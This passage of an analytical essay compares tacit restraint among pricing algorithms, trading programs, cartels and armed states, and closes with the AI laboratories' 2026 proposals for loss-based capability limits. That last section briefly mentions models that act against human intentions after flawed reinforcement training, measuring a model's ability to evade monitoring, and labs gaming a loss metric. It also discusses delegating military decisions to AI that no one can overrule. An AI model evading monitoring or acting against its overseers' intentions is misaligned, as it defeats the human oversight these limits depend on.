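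Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that noise can change why programs hold back. In their simulated financial market, several speculators know what an asset is worth. Each has an incentive to trade heavily on this knowledge, but heavy trading moves the price toward the true value and leaves less profit for all of them. Holding back here means trading less. The speculators cannot see each other's trades, and other traders add noise to the price by buying and selling at random.

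When there is little random trading and many investors ignore news about the asset, the programs learn price triggers, meaning that they trade lightly until a large price movement sets off heavy trading. Early in training, heavy trading looks best, so they all trade heavily and their profits fall. By experimenting occasionally, they then learn that light trading earns more after moderate price movements. Light trading keeps price movements moderate, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large movement, heavy trading still looks best, and the programs' return to it works as a punishment because it lowers their profits.

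If random trading is heavy, traders can't infer enough from the price about what the others did, and the triggers stop working. The triggers also fail at any level of random trading when few investors ignore the news, because speculators then have to trade so cautiously to protect their private information that little about anyone's conduct can be inferred from the price. In many of these markets the programs still make collusive profits, but through biased learning.

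Trading programs can become too cautious because bad luck distorts their estimates for longer than good luck does. Suppose a heavy trade earns 10 on average, but luck can add or subtract 50, while a light trade earns a steady 6. A program that earns 60 on its first heavy trade keeps trading heavily and eventually corrects its estimate to 10. A program that loses 40 avoids heavy trades from then on, so it seldom gets the results that would correct its estimate. The resulting caution benefits all the programs, and Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

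Less noise and more patience both increase collusion based on price triggers, but when collusion comes from biased learning, less noise reduces it and patience has little effect. Tran and Yu's simulated traders held back although nobody retaliated against heavy trading, so biased learning may explain their restraint.

Security rivalry is noisy, so biased learning may be the more relevant mechanism, but it need not favour peace. Programs that learn this way avoid the option that exposes them most to bad luck. In the financial market, that option is heavy trading. For a state, it may be restraint, because a state that holds back risks a disastrous attack. A military program with this bias could abandon restraint after one simulated invasion and never try it again.

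Goldstein (2026), in a presentation to the European Central Bank's forum, describes newer work on trading programs that plan ahead. According to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, these programs may coordinate across several periods, trading aggressively together to create a bubble and then selling together at the expense of investors who bought because the price was rising. Better planning could likewise help the delegates of two large states cooperate against a weaker neighbour.

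### Inspections that reveal targets

Disarming states could in principle see each other's moves without noise by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if inspection did nothing else, two states could always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn where the permitted ones are and how to destroy them. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack.

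Suppose a state gains 8 if it cheats undetected and loses 12 if it is caught. Inspections then have to catch cheating at least 40 percent of the time to deter it. Suppose also that the inspecting state values the deal at 3 more than an attack, but that inspections good enough to catch cheating with probability τ reveal secrets that make an attack worth 10τ more. The inspected state is then safe from attack only while τ is below 30 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, so no deal is possible. If inspectors learned half as many secrets, the limit would rise to 60 percent, and any τ between 40 and 60 percent would work.

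Sellers don't face this problem, because a shop has to show its prices to customers anyway, and seeing them doesn't help a rival physically attack the shop.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To prove that they had stopped, he would have had to open his palaces and the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected him from assassination, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that he had weapons. The 2003 invasion was partly a response to a false alarm, in the sense used above, and it could not be reversed. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened without this conflict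 between openness and security, but that is hard to establish because Washington also wanted to remove Saddam.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so states could track their rivals' construction through spies and newspapers, without inspectors. But states could quickly turn conscripts and civilian aircraft factories to war, and only intrusive inspection would have shown whether they were preparing to do so. Britain refused such inspection partly because it would have revealed how few supplies it had, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it.

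The design of an inspection can sometimes resolve the conflict. In the 1980s negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty relied on more limited ones. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

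Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But their evidence consists largely of the reasons officials gave for refusing inspection, and officials may use security as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

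### Missiles that everyone can count

States sometimes reveal their military strength to rivals. Axelrod and Keohane pointed out that the superpowers published counts of their missiles. The superpowers had good reason to do this, since a threat of retaliation works only if the enemy knows about it. Satellites then let each side check the other's large forces without the other's permission. According to Coe and Vaynman, this is why the superpowers could agree on limits in SALT I after similar negotiations over a freeze had failed in 1964.

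Monitoring also does not have to catch every violation. A state can accept weaker inspections under a high arms limit than under a low one, because a secret addition matters less when both arsenals are large.

Some of this openness has since disappeared. According to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, a publication of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty's transparency arrangements a year after invading Ukraine. States had already abandoned the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. They can still observe each other by satellite without a treaty, but satellite images don't show what an inspector could see inside a building.

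AI could make satellites more useful by searching images faster than human analysts can. Vaynman examined this possibility in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) and warned that better monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because the same information can give a military advantage. For example, a state can verify a limit on mobile missile launchers with a count that is months old, but to destroy them it needs to know where they are now. Surveillance that improves the count helps restraint, but if it can follow every launcher continuously, it also makes a first strike against the other side's retaliatory forces more likely to succeed.

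### Counting software

Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than equally powerful warships, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. A cyber weapon that exploits an unknown flaw may also become useless after an inspection, because the other side can repair the flaw once it has seen the weapon, whereas a battleship still works after an inspector has measured it. Publicly naming an attacker can hurt the victim in a similar way, since the evidence may reveal how the victim found out and help the next intruder avoid detection.

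Counting AI systems would reveal even less. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and the same system may be harmless or dangerous depending on its instructions and the equipment it controls. States would not know what to count unless they agreed on how to measure ability.

Rival states could count some of each other's hardware. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons is easier to verify than a ban on turning it into bombs, because production requires a few large plants. Like those plants, the largest data centres take up a lot of space and use a great deal of electricity. But a satellite image cannot show whether a data centre is training a military system or answering customers' questions. A strict limit on data centres would also restrict civilian work, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify the wish to preserve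 such work as a basic obstacle to controlling technology with both uses.

A government could try to reassure its rival by handing over the complete program of its AI delegate. The rival could then test whether the delegate holds back until someone defects. It could also calculate the best plan for defeating the delegate, as researchers did with the complete tables of the pricing programs.

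## Whether faster reactions make restraint more likely

A rival that had read a delegate's program would know how soon it retaliates as well as how. Software can respond much faster than a general staff, and in the simplest version of the theory, a faster response has the same effect as greater patience. If a player discounts the future at a rate of r a year and its rival takes t years to respond, the discount factor is

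δ = e^(−rt).

T, R and P are now yearly rates of income. A defector earns T until its rival responds and P from then on, so restraint still requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The table keeps R = 3 and P = 1 and sets the discount rate at 10 percent a year.

| What a defector earns a year (T) | Discount factor that restraint requires | Slowest response that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6.9 years |
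| 21 | 0.90 | About a year |
| 101 | 0.98 | About ten weeks |
| 1,001 | 0.998 | About a week |

When T is 101, a defector gains an extra 98 a year until its rival responds. Over ten weeks that comes to a little under 20, about as much as the defector loses by earning 1 a year instead of 3 from then on. If the rival responds within a week, the gain is far too small to make defection worthwhile.

People in laboratories behave roughly as this predicts. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of subjects play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, earning money continuously and free to switch moves at any moment. In most versions the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent. With the minute split into eight rounds, the rate was less than half as high. Everyone knew when the game would end, so the usual argument about last rounds predicts no cooperation at all.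 But a player who can react in a fraction of a second loses almost nothing by waiting for the other to defect first.

A faster response reduces only the gains that a defector builds up before the victim responds. In the example, a defector whose payoff falls from 3 a year to 1 a year forever suffers a loss worth 20. If seizing an island or sinking a fleet brings an immediate gain of more than 20, the defector benefits even if this punishment starts at once, so the victim needs a harsher one to deter the attack.

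### Programs as commitments

Software may also make a promise more believable, because a program follows its pricing rule until somebody changes it, while a manager can drop a policy as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, argues that firms that can learn each other's programs will inevitably end up colluding.

He illustrates the idea with two firms that sell for two days. Each earns 2 a day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1's program starts at the low price and then copies whatever firm 2 charged the day before. Firm 2 knows this when it chooses its own program. If firm 2 charges the low price on the first day, it earns 1 that day and probably 1 again on the second. If it charges the high price, it earns nothing on the first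 day, but firm 1's program will then raise its price, and firm 2 can earn 3 on the second day by undercutting it.

The only risk is that firm 1 revises its program overnight, which happens with probability µ. Firm 2 earns at least 3 − 2µ if it starts high and at most 2 + 2µ if it starts low, so it raises its price whenever µ is below one quarter. The restraint is hardly stable, because firm 2 still undercuts on the last day, but a fixed and readable program makes raising the price worthwhile for a purely selfish rival.

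Salcedo proves a much stronger result for competition with no last day. If customers arrive often enough and firms revise their programs rarely enough, the firms' joint profits end up close to the monopoly level in every equilibrium. The ordinary theory of repeated games does not guarantee this, because it also allows permanent mutual defection as an equilibrium.

The result depends on firms decoding each other's programs before those programs change. For this reason, Calvano and colleagues call the result's practical relevance controversial in their working paper *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*. Their own Q-learning programs never see a rival's table and keep changing while they learn.

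Firms can commit themselves through speed alone, without reading each other's code. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from the five largest online retailers of those drugs in the United States. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them only early on Sundays. For the same product, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more. The retailers differed in other ways too, so speed may not explain the whole gap.

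To see why a difference in speed could raise prices, suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price in dollars, plus its rival's price. If they choose at the same moment, both charge $4 and earn $32. If one can change its price only on Sundays and the other responds within the hour, the slow seller knows that any price cut will lead its rival to cut too. It charges $4.29, the fast seller charges $4.07, and they earn $32.14 and $33.15. The fast seller always picks the price that earns it the most, and does not cut its price to punish its rival. Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in speed raised average prices at the five retailers by about 5 percent. They add that such gains could make a cartel harder to sustain, because a firm has less to fear from a return to competition when competition is more profitable.

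An arms race could work in a similar way. A state that builds slowly may order fewer missiles if it knows that a faster rival will match every addition. However, the model assumes that the fast side keeps to its rule between updates, and that the slow side can withstand being undercut until its next update. A retailer can lose sales until its next price update, but a state with the slower army may be defeated before it can respond.

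To give a rival the assurance that Salcedo's firms have, a state would have to hand over its delegate's program, prove that only this program controls its forces, and be unable to replace it before the rival could respond. Governments often patch their software and would surely want to overrule a delegate in a crisis. In the two-day example, if the chance of an overnight revision is 40 percent, firm 2 could earn as much as 2.8 by starting low and as little as 2.2 by starting high, so the program no longer guarantees a price rise. A government could make its commitment more believable by giving up the power to overrule its delegate, but then nobody could stop the delegate from responding to a false alarm.

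### Decisions on too little evidence

In the formula e^(−rt), a shorter delay has the same effect as a lower discount rate. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that this equivalence holds only when players observe each other perfectly. With noisy observation, a lower discount rate still makes cooperation easier. But when the rate is already low, letting players change their moves more often or giving them information sooner makes cooperation harder.

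Suppose that a state's warning system sounds an average of one alarm a year when its rival holds back and four a year when the rival is secretly arming. A government that decides every day must usually base its decision on one alarm or none, and an alarm on any given day is about four times as likely if the rival is arming. A government that decides once a year can require at least three alarms before it acts. It will then act 76 percent of the time if the rival is arming and 8 percent of the time if it isn't, a ratio of more than nine to one. But waiting lets a defector keep its gains for longer, so it makes sense only when the temptation to defect is moderate.

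Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, found conditions under which frequent moves make collusion impossible. As in Green and Porter's cartel, two firms choose how much to produce and see only a noisy market price. The noise arrives continuously, without sudden events. On average the price is 1 minus total output, so two colluding firms that produce 0.25 each get an average price of 0.50. The most profitable way for one firm to cheat is to produce 0.375, which lowers the average price by 0.125.

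In the numerical example, random shocks typically move the yearly average price by 0.03 and the daily average by 0.57. Cheating is therefore obvious over a year but hard to distinguish from random shocks over a day. A cutoff price that caught one-day cheating half the time would also trigger a price war after about 41 percent of days when no one cheated.

Because a day's cheating gains very little, the firms could choose a stricter cutoff and accept that they will usually miss cheating. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that this does not work, because as the firms move more and more often, the false alarms needed to deter cheating cancel out all the benefits of collusion. At an interest rate of 10 percent, firms that move 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5 percent more than under competition, while full collusion would bring them 12.5 percent more. They do considerably better moving about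 once a year. If they move much less often than that, collusion again becomes difficult because they take too long to respond to cheating.

The ability to react to daily prices would undermine an agreement between firms to judge each other only by the yearly average, because they would still see the average taking shape. After several good months, a firm could safely overproduce, because the average would almost certainly stay above the cutoff. After several bad months, each firm would leave it to the other to cut output and bring the average back above the cutoff.

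The producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, faced a version of this problem when they formed a cartel. Their first agreement, on a target price, failed partly because a low price did not show who had sold too much. They then had their trade association collect output figures from each company once a month. These figures arrived more slowly than price information, but they showed which companies had cheated, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less.

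This impossibility result does not apply directly to two armed states, because it requires a signal that depends only on the two sides' combined actions, and hostile states usually know whose tanks they are looking at. A missile launch is also a sudden event, so the model of Pearce and colleagues, in which signals arrive one at a time, is closer to a crisis. In that model, some restraint survives frequent moves if the signals are alarms. No restraint survives if the only signals are reassuring ones, because a day without good news proves almost nothing. Cyber operations are closer to the conditions of the impossibility result, since it is hard to tell who carried them out.

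In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the theory on people. Their subjects chose outputs, saw noisy prices and had to wait different lengths of time before changing their output. Quick reactions no longer helped them collude.

### Programs that move at different times

In the Calvano market, both programs change their prices at the same time, which real sellers rarely do. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let each program change its price at random times and varied how often the two changed prices together.

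Programs without memory stopped colluding when they never moved at the same time. Their collusion is the joint habit that Banchio and Mantegazza described, which requires both programs to return to high prices at about the same time. When they moved at separate times, a program that returned to the high price faced a rival still charging the low one and soon went back to undercutting. In one run, two programs formed the habit over 100,000 simultaneous updates and then switched to updating at separate times. They never recovered the habit and ended up defecting most of the time.

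Among programs with memory, profits depended on the information they had about their rival's prices. Programs given the rival's current price kept their profits high even when the two never set prices at the same time, and they still responded to a price cut by lowering their own price and then raising it again. Programs given only the rival's average price since their own last move hardly learned to punish price cuts, and they earned barely more than programs that chose prices at random. Conjeaud and colleagues ran each setting only ten times. They also did not pair the programs with new partners, so the high prices among programs given the current price may still depend on the programs' familiarity with each other.

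Petrol markets offer a rough comparison. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, and most academic studies have found higher prices and tacit collusion there. Germany also publishes prices but lets stations choose when to change them, and research found that its disclosure rule increased competition.

Rival states resemble the programs that failed to collude. They each set defence budgets on their own schedule, and their intelligence services often deliver a summary of the past few months instead of the rival's current position. Faster decisions would not change either.

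### Seconds in a crisis, years in an arms race

Suppose a state needs a year to discover a secret missile programme, a month to decide what to do and three years to build missiles of its own. A delegate that decides in one second shortens the response from 49 months to 48. If a defector earns 21 a year in the meantime, the table at the start of this section gives a limit of about 12 months, so both responses come far too late. AI could help more by finding the programme sooner or by speeding up the state's own missile production, although the defector's production might speed up as well.

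In a crisis, the time people take to decide can be most of the delay, so delegating the decision to an algorithm could shorten it greatly. That would also leave less time in which better evidence might arrive. Some fear that this could lead to fighting before anyone has chosen to fight, a possibility known as "flash war". The term appears in *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of AI and deterrence from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

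RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One exploratory game can show how this might happen, but not how often.

The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. Leaving more of the decision to a machine was in effect a commitment like the one in Salcedo's model, and the players accepted a greater risk of accidents in exchange. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Many pricing programs had the same weakness, since they cut their prices when a rival raised its own.

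A state's need for a fast delegate depends on whether its forces would survive an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists speed among the dangers of AI in nuclear matters, but argues that its effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. A government whose submarines will survive can take an hour to check an alarm. One that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has a strong reason to automate the response, and its false alarms would be the most dangerous.

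### Small incidents and the great crisis

If fast delegates held back in thousands of minor incidents at sea or in computer networks, they still might not hold back in a major crisis. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod 1979) argues that a double agent, a broken code or a secret weapon usually loses its value once the enemy finds out about it, so a rational government saves it for an occasion that is worth the loss. In the Second World War, Britain had the German agents under its control send home a good deal of accurate information, so Germany trusted them when they lied about where the Allies would land in 1944.

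*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applies the same model to cyber weapons and illustrates it with a die. Each year, a throw sets the stake at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Suppose a weapon works only once but stays usable until then, and a gain next year is worth 0.9 of the same gain today. By the paper's formula, using the weapon at the first opportunity is worth 10.5 on average, while waiting for a stake of 32 is worth 21.3. The best plan is therefore to do nothing on five throws out of six.

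Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or to be waiting for a great crisis before attacking. Twenty years pass with many small incidents, no great crisis and no attack. Both kinds of rival would have behaved this way, so the government should still consider them equally likely, no matter how many small incidents there were.

Waiting is less attractive when a weapon may stop working. Axelrod and Iliev think the makers of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, were under pressure to use it soon, because it relied on four unknown software flaws and Iran might have found any of them. But they cite evidence that outsiders rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two popular browsers over three years, so states can probably hold some cyber weapons for a long time before using them.

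Axelrod warns that leaders may be too confident of predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also argues that better means of observation may increase the potential for deception. This is plausible, because a government that watches its rival closely has a longer record to be misled by. Like Jervis, he thinks treaties with evenly sized stages are a partial remedy. A crisis does not come in such stages, but a rival with a copy of the delegate's program could at least test it in simulated crises with very large stakes, instead of relying on how it behaved in small ones.

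## Firms that restrain prices but compete in capacity and research

Firms that avoid competing on price often compete hard in other ways. Two airlines may charge the same high fare for years while each keeps adding flights to take passengers from the other. Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, called such markets semicollusive because the firms collude over something they can change quickly, such as price, and compete over something long-lasting, such as capacity. If this pattern is common, whether players restrain themselves or compete may depend more on the kind of move they are making than on whether they are firms or states.

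Steen and Sørgard (2009), in their survey *Semicollusion*, explain why price is the natural thing to collude on. A firm can usually see a rival's price and respond at once. A rival's research spending is harder to see, and the size of a plant is hard to change once it is built. Price therefore offers the visibility and quick feedback that restraint needs, while capacity and research are more like armaments in these respects.

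### How a high price starts a capacity race

High prices can also make firms compete harder in capacity. Chaim Fershtman and Neil Gandal showed this in 1994 with a model that Steen and Sørgard set out in detail. In a version with round numbers, two firms first build capacity at $10 a unit and then set prices. Production adds no further cost, and at a price of p dollars customers buy 100 − p units. If the firms compete at both stages, each builds 30 units, the price is $40, and each earns 30 × (40 − 10) = $900.

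Now suppose both expect to collude on price once the plants are standing. The capacity is paid for by then, so the best joint price is $50, at which customers buy 50 units and spend $2,500. The firms divide the sales in proportion to their capacity, as many real cartels have done. Firm 1 therefore earns

2,500 × k₁ / (k₁ + k₂) − 10k₁,

where k₁ and k₂ are the two capacities. The firms need only 25 units each. But if firm 1 builds a 26th, its share of sales rises from 50 to about 51 percent, which brings in about $24.50 and costs $10. Its rival has the same incentive. They stop only when another unit brings in no more than it costs. With equal capacities of k, an extra unit brings in 2,500/(4k), which equals $10 when k is 62.5.

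Each firm then sells 25 units, leaves 37.5 idle and earns $625. Both would have earned more by competing on price as well, and the most (about $1,010) by colluding on capacity too. This ranking holds whenever capacity costs less than $25 a unit. Cheaper capacity doesn't help the firms, because they build more of it and still spend half their revenue on it. They also can't easily escape by promising to compete on price later, because the high price will always earn them more once the plants exist.

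Fershtman and Gandal found much the same when the firms compete in research that lowers their costs. Firms that expect to collude on price do more research, and if research is cheap enough they end up with less profit than under full competition. Brod and Shivakumar (1999) let each firm learn from its rival's discoveries. Price collusion still led to more research, but when enough knowledge spilled over, both firms gained from colluding. But in a 2002 model by Mukherjee, where research may fail, price collusion can reduce research if success is unlikely.

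### Norwegian cement and Norwegian airlines

Norway's cement producers had a legal cartel that worked almost exactly like the model. After a price war in the early 1920s, they set up a joint sales office, which decided how much cement to sell at home and gave each firm a share of those sales based on its capacity. The firms exported the rest at the world price. Röller and Steen (2005), in *On the Workings of a Cartel*, found that production rose by 150 percent between 1955 and 1968 while Norwegian consumption rose by only 50 percent. By 1968 the firms were exporting 828,000 tonnes a year, almost as much as the industry had produced in 1955, for less than it cost to make. They merged that year, and the merged company closed the excess capacity during the 1970s.

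The cartel had existed for three decades before this race began. Röller and Steen point out that until the mid-1950s firms needed the government's permission to expand, because imported equipment was scarce. The incentive to overbuild may have existed all along, with the state preventing firms from acting on it.

Unlike the cement producers, Norway's two main airlines, SAS and Braathens, had no written rule for sharing sales when the government opened most domestic routes to competition in April 1994. *Deregulating Norwegian Airlines*, by Salvanes, Steen and Sørgard, reports that a Braathens representative promised to match any SAS offer "within an hour". Another said that whoever started a price war would have an advantage for only a day or two. When Braathens priced a discount ticket five kroner below the SAS equivalent, SAS immediately cut its own by five kroner. Full fares for business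 travellers stayed high.

The airlines competed on seats and departure times instead of price. Salvanes and colleagues compared twelve routes from 1985 to 1996, half of which still had only one airline after 1994. Capacity grew significantly more on the routes with two airlines. On those routes, capacity also responded more strongly to demand in large markets, which is consistent with collusion on price but not with price competition. The smaller airline on a route tended to schedule its departures close to the larger one's, especially at the hours when business travelers fly. Braathens blamed its poor first quarter of 1996 on the competition and noted that its own added capacity had not helped much.

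This is an imperfect example of tacit collusion, because the rules let the airlines meet to discuss future full fares so that passengers could switch between airlines. Secret discounts to large customers also make true prices uncertain. But the airlines still raced to add capacity, even though they were allowed to discuss fares.

Other industries show a similar pattern. British refrigerator makers spent 3.5 to 4 percent of sales revenue on advertising in 1958, when they still colluded on price, and 1.1 percent ten years later, when they no longer did. Steen and Sørgard know of only one direct test for research spending. Günster and colleagues (2009) studied firms that the European Commission had fined for price fixing and found that they spent more on research in the years their cartels were active.

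States at peace avoid war much as the airlines avoided price wars, but each side's share of whatever they bargain over depends partly on its forces. A more valuable peace could therefore give each side more reason to arm for a larger share. Some models of semicollusion resemble an arms race even more closely. In one by Osborne and Pitchik (1987), firms build plants they don't need because the ability to flood the market gives them more bargaining power when they divide the profit. In another, by Davidson and Deneckere (1990), idle capacity lets firms punish a firm that breaks the collusive price. The wasteful capacity in that model helps sustain the restraint on prices, as large arsenals help sustain peace between two states that deter each other.

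Firms do sometimes restrain capacity. CCLE, a research centre at Stellenbosch University, cites steel producers that close blast furnaces and airlines that quietly agree not to add seats. In 1992, Dick studied twelve Japanese industries with export cartels. Four performed well, and three of those limited quantities as well as prices. Coca-Cola and Pepsi seem to have colluded on advertising between 1968 and 1986 while competing on price. Rivals can easily see a closed furnace or a television advertisement, so these cases suggest that visibility matters more than whether the move concerns price. Several of the cases also involved explicit agreements, whereas the pricing programs restrained prices without any.

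### Driving a rival out

A firm can sometimes eliminate its rival, as a state can with a decisive move. In predatory pricing, it accepts losses until a weaker competitor fails, then raises its prices. The two sellers with costs of $20, for example, earn $800 a month each at the monopoly price. If the richer one drops its price to $10 and the other has to match it, customers buy 90 units a month and each seller loses $450. If the poorer one goes bankrupt after six months, the survivor has given up $7,500 compared with continued restraint. It then earns an extra $800 a month, which makes up for that loss in under ten months. But if a new competitor ends those extra profits after six months, the survivor will have recovered only $4,800.

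The legal scholar Robert Bork argued in 1978 that predation probably does not exist, partly because such newcomers would arrive too soon. Economists still disagree about how common it is. One of the best-documented cases is the American Sugar Refining Company, which controlled 95 percent of the American sugar market by 1895. *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) examined the company's price wars after two major episodes of entry. It concluded that both were predatory, based on comparisons of prices with costs and on margins lower than ordinary competition would have produced. The company fought only when the cost was small relative to what it stood to gain or lose. The clearest benefit was being able to buy its competitors for less afterward. It is less certain whether the price wars also discouraged others from building refineries. The case shows that predation can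 be profitable, but not how often it is.

Theory suggests that patience can make price wars more likely. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) changes the standard model of repeated competition only by allowing firms to go bankrupt permanently. A firm's chance of surviving a price war depends on its financial strength, which rises and falls at random. Under some conditions, including a ban on new entrants, patient firms always start a price war immediately and continue until at most one is left. Impatience can help sustain collusion in this model, and so can the threat of new entrants, perhaps because it makes a monopoly less valuable. Patience can also work against restraint between states when one of them has a decisive move.

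Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015) found that the usual trigger strategies can fail when firms have limited funds. A return to ordinary competition is no longer a stable punishment if one firm could use it to ruin the other. They therefore give special attention to cases where no firm can bankrupt its rival without going bankrupt itself. This resembles the logic of a secure second strike.

Unlike the sellers in the Calvano market, some firms can ruin a rival. These firms are more like hostile states, but they still have some protection that states lack. The prospect of new competitors can discourage a firm from ruining a rival, but it does little to discourage a conqueror, because a defeated great power is not replaced within months. The owners of a failing refinery can also sell it and keep the money, so losing a price war is less frightening than losing a war.

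### The AI laboratories' proposed limits

The companies building the most advanced AI models compete in research and computing power, where the theory of semicollusion gives little reason to expect tacit restraint. Much of their research is hidden. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Rivals cannot make their own restraint depend on evidence they do not see.

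The laboratories have started to discuss limits openly instead. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Progress past each threshold would require proof of sufficient safeguards. In a short commentary of the same title, the education researcher Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

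A lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI reports its logarithm, known as the loss, and measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training. A limit would be set as a value of this loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, equivalent to choosing the next fragment of text from that many equally likely options.

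Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them:

- Loss misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and would reach a limit first, although it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.
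- A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as able, at almost no cost to itself.
- A limit on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

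The third drawback is again semicollusion. Laboratories that restrained one stage of training could compete in the other, just as Norway's airlines restrained fares but competed on seat capacity. The remedy is also similar. The most successful Japanese cartels limited more than one thing, and Kaplan would track not only loss but also the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

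Each addition makes the agreement harder to define. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss a proposed limit on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid the limit. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would also restrict safety research. They therefore allow exceptions, but would rather prohibit some harmless work than let dangerous work through.

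Verification is no easier, because each laboratory calculates its loss on its own private code and the figures are not comparable. The Rupture Brief also notes that OpenAI's essay names no outside verifier. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams. That could help if the evaluators can tell rivals enough to reassure them without revealing the research.

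OpenAI also reported that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost". One company's restraint becomes mutual only if the others see it and respond. If competitors first learned of the pause from the essay in late November, it could not have influenced what they did in September. The proposals are for explicit limits, debated in public, and evidently do not depend on the laboratories reaching those limits by silently watching one another.

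### What competition law allows

An explicit agreement raises a legal question that tacit restraint mostly avoids, although Steen and Sørgard note that the legal boundary between the two is unclear. A laboratory that decided independently to slow down would be legally safer. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as limits that laboratories could adopt individually. Such limits may be easier to defend than a joint contract, but companies that publicly negotiate the same numerical limit are certainly communicating.

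Authorities have tolerated cooperation on research more than cooperation on price. When Steen and Sørgard wrote, the European Union exempted joint research from its general ban if the firms met certain conditions, including a limit on their market share. But the exemption is usually justified on the grounds that firms discover more by working together, whereas firms that agreed to a ceiling on research would discover less, or at least later. In American cases on advertising restrictions, the outcome can depend heavily on the details. A dentists' association in California was eventually allowed to keep its restrictions, while the Federal Trade Commission ruled against two record companies that had agreed not to promote their old Three Tenors albums during the launch of a new one.

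Steen and Sørgard would be stricter about joint research in industries where it might help firms collude on price. The same worry applies to competing AI companies that meet to discuss safety limits. Safety could strongly justify an agreement, but competition authorities would still have reason to ask whether the agreement also protected profits.

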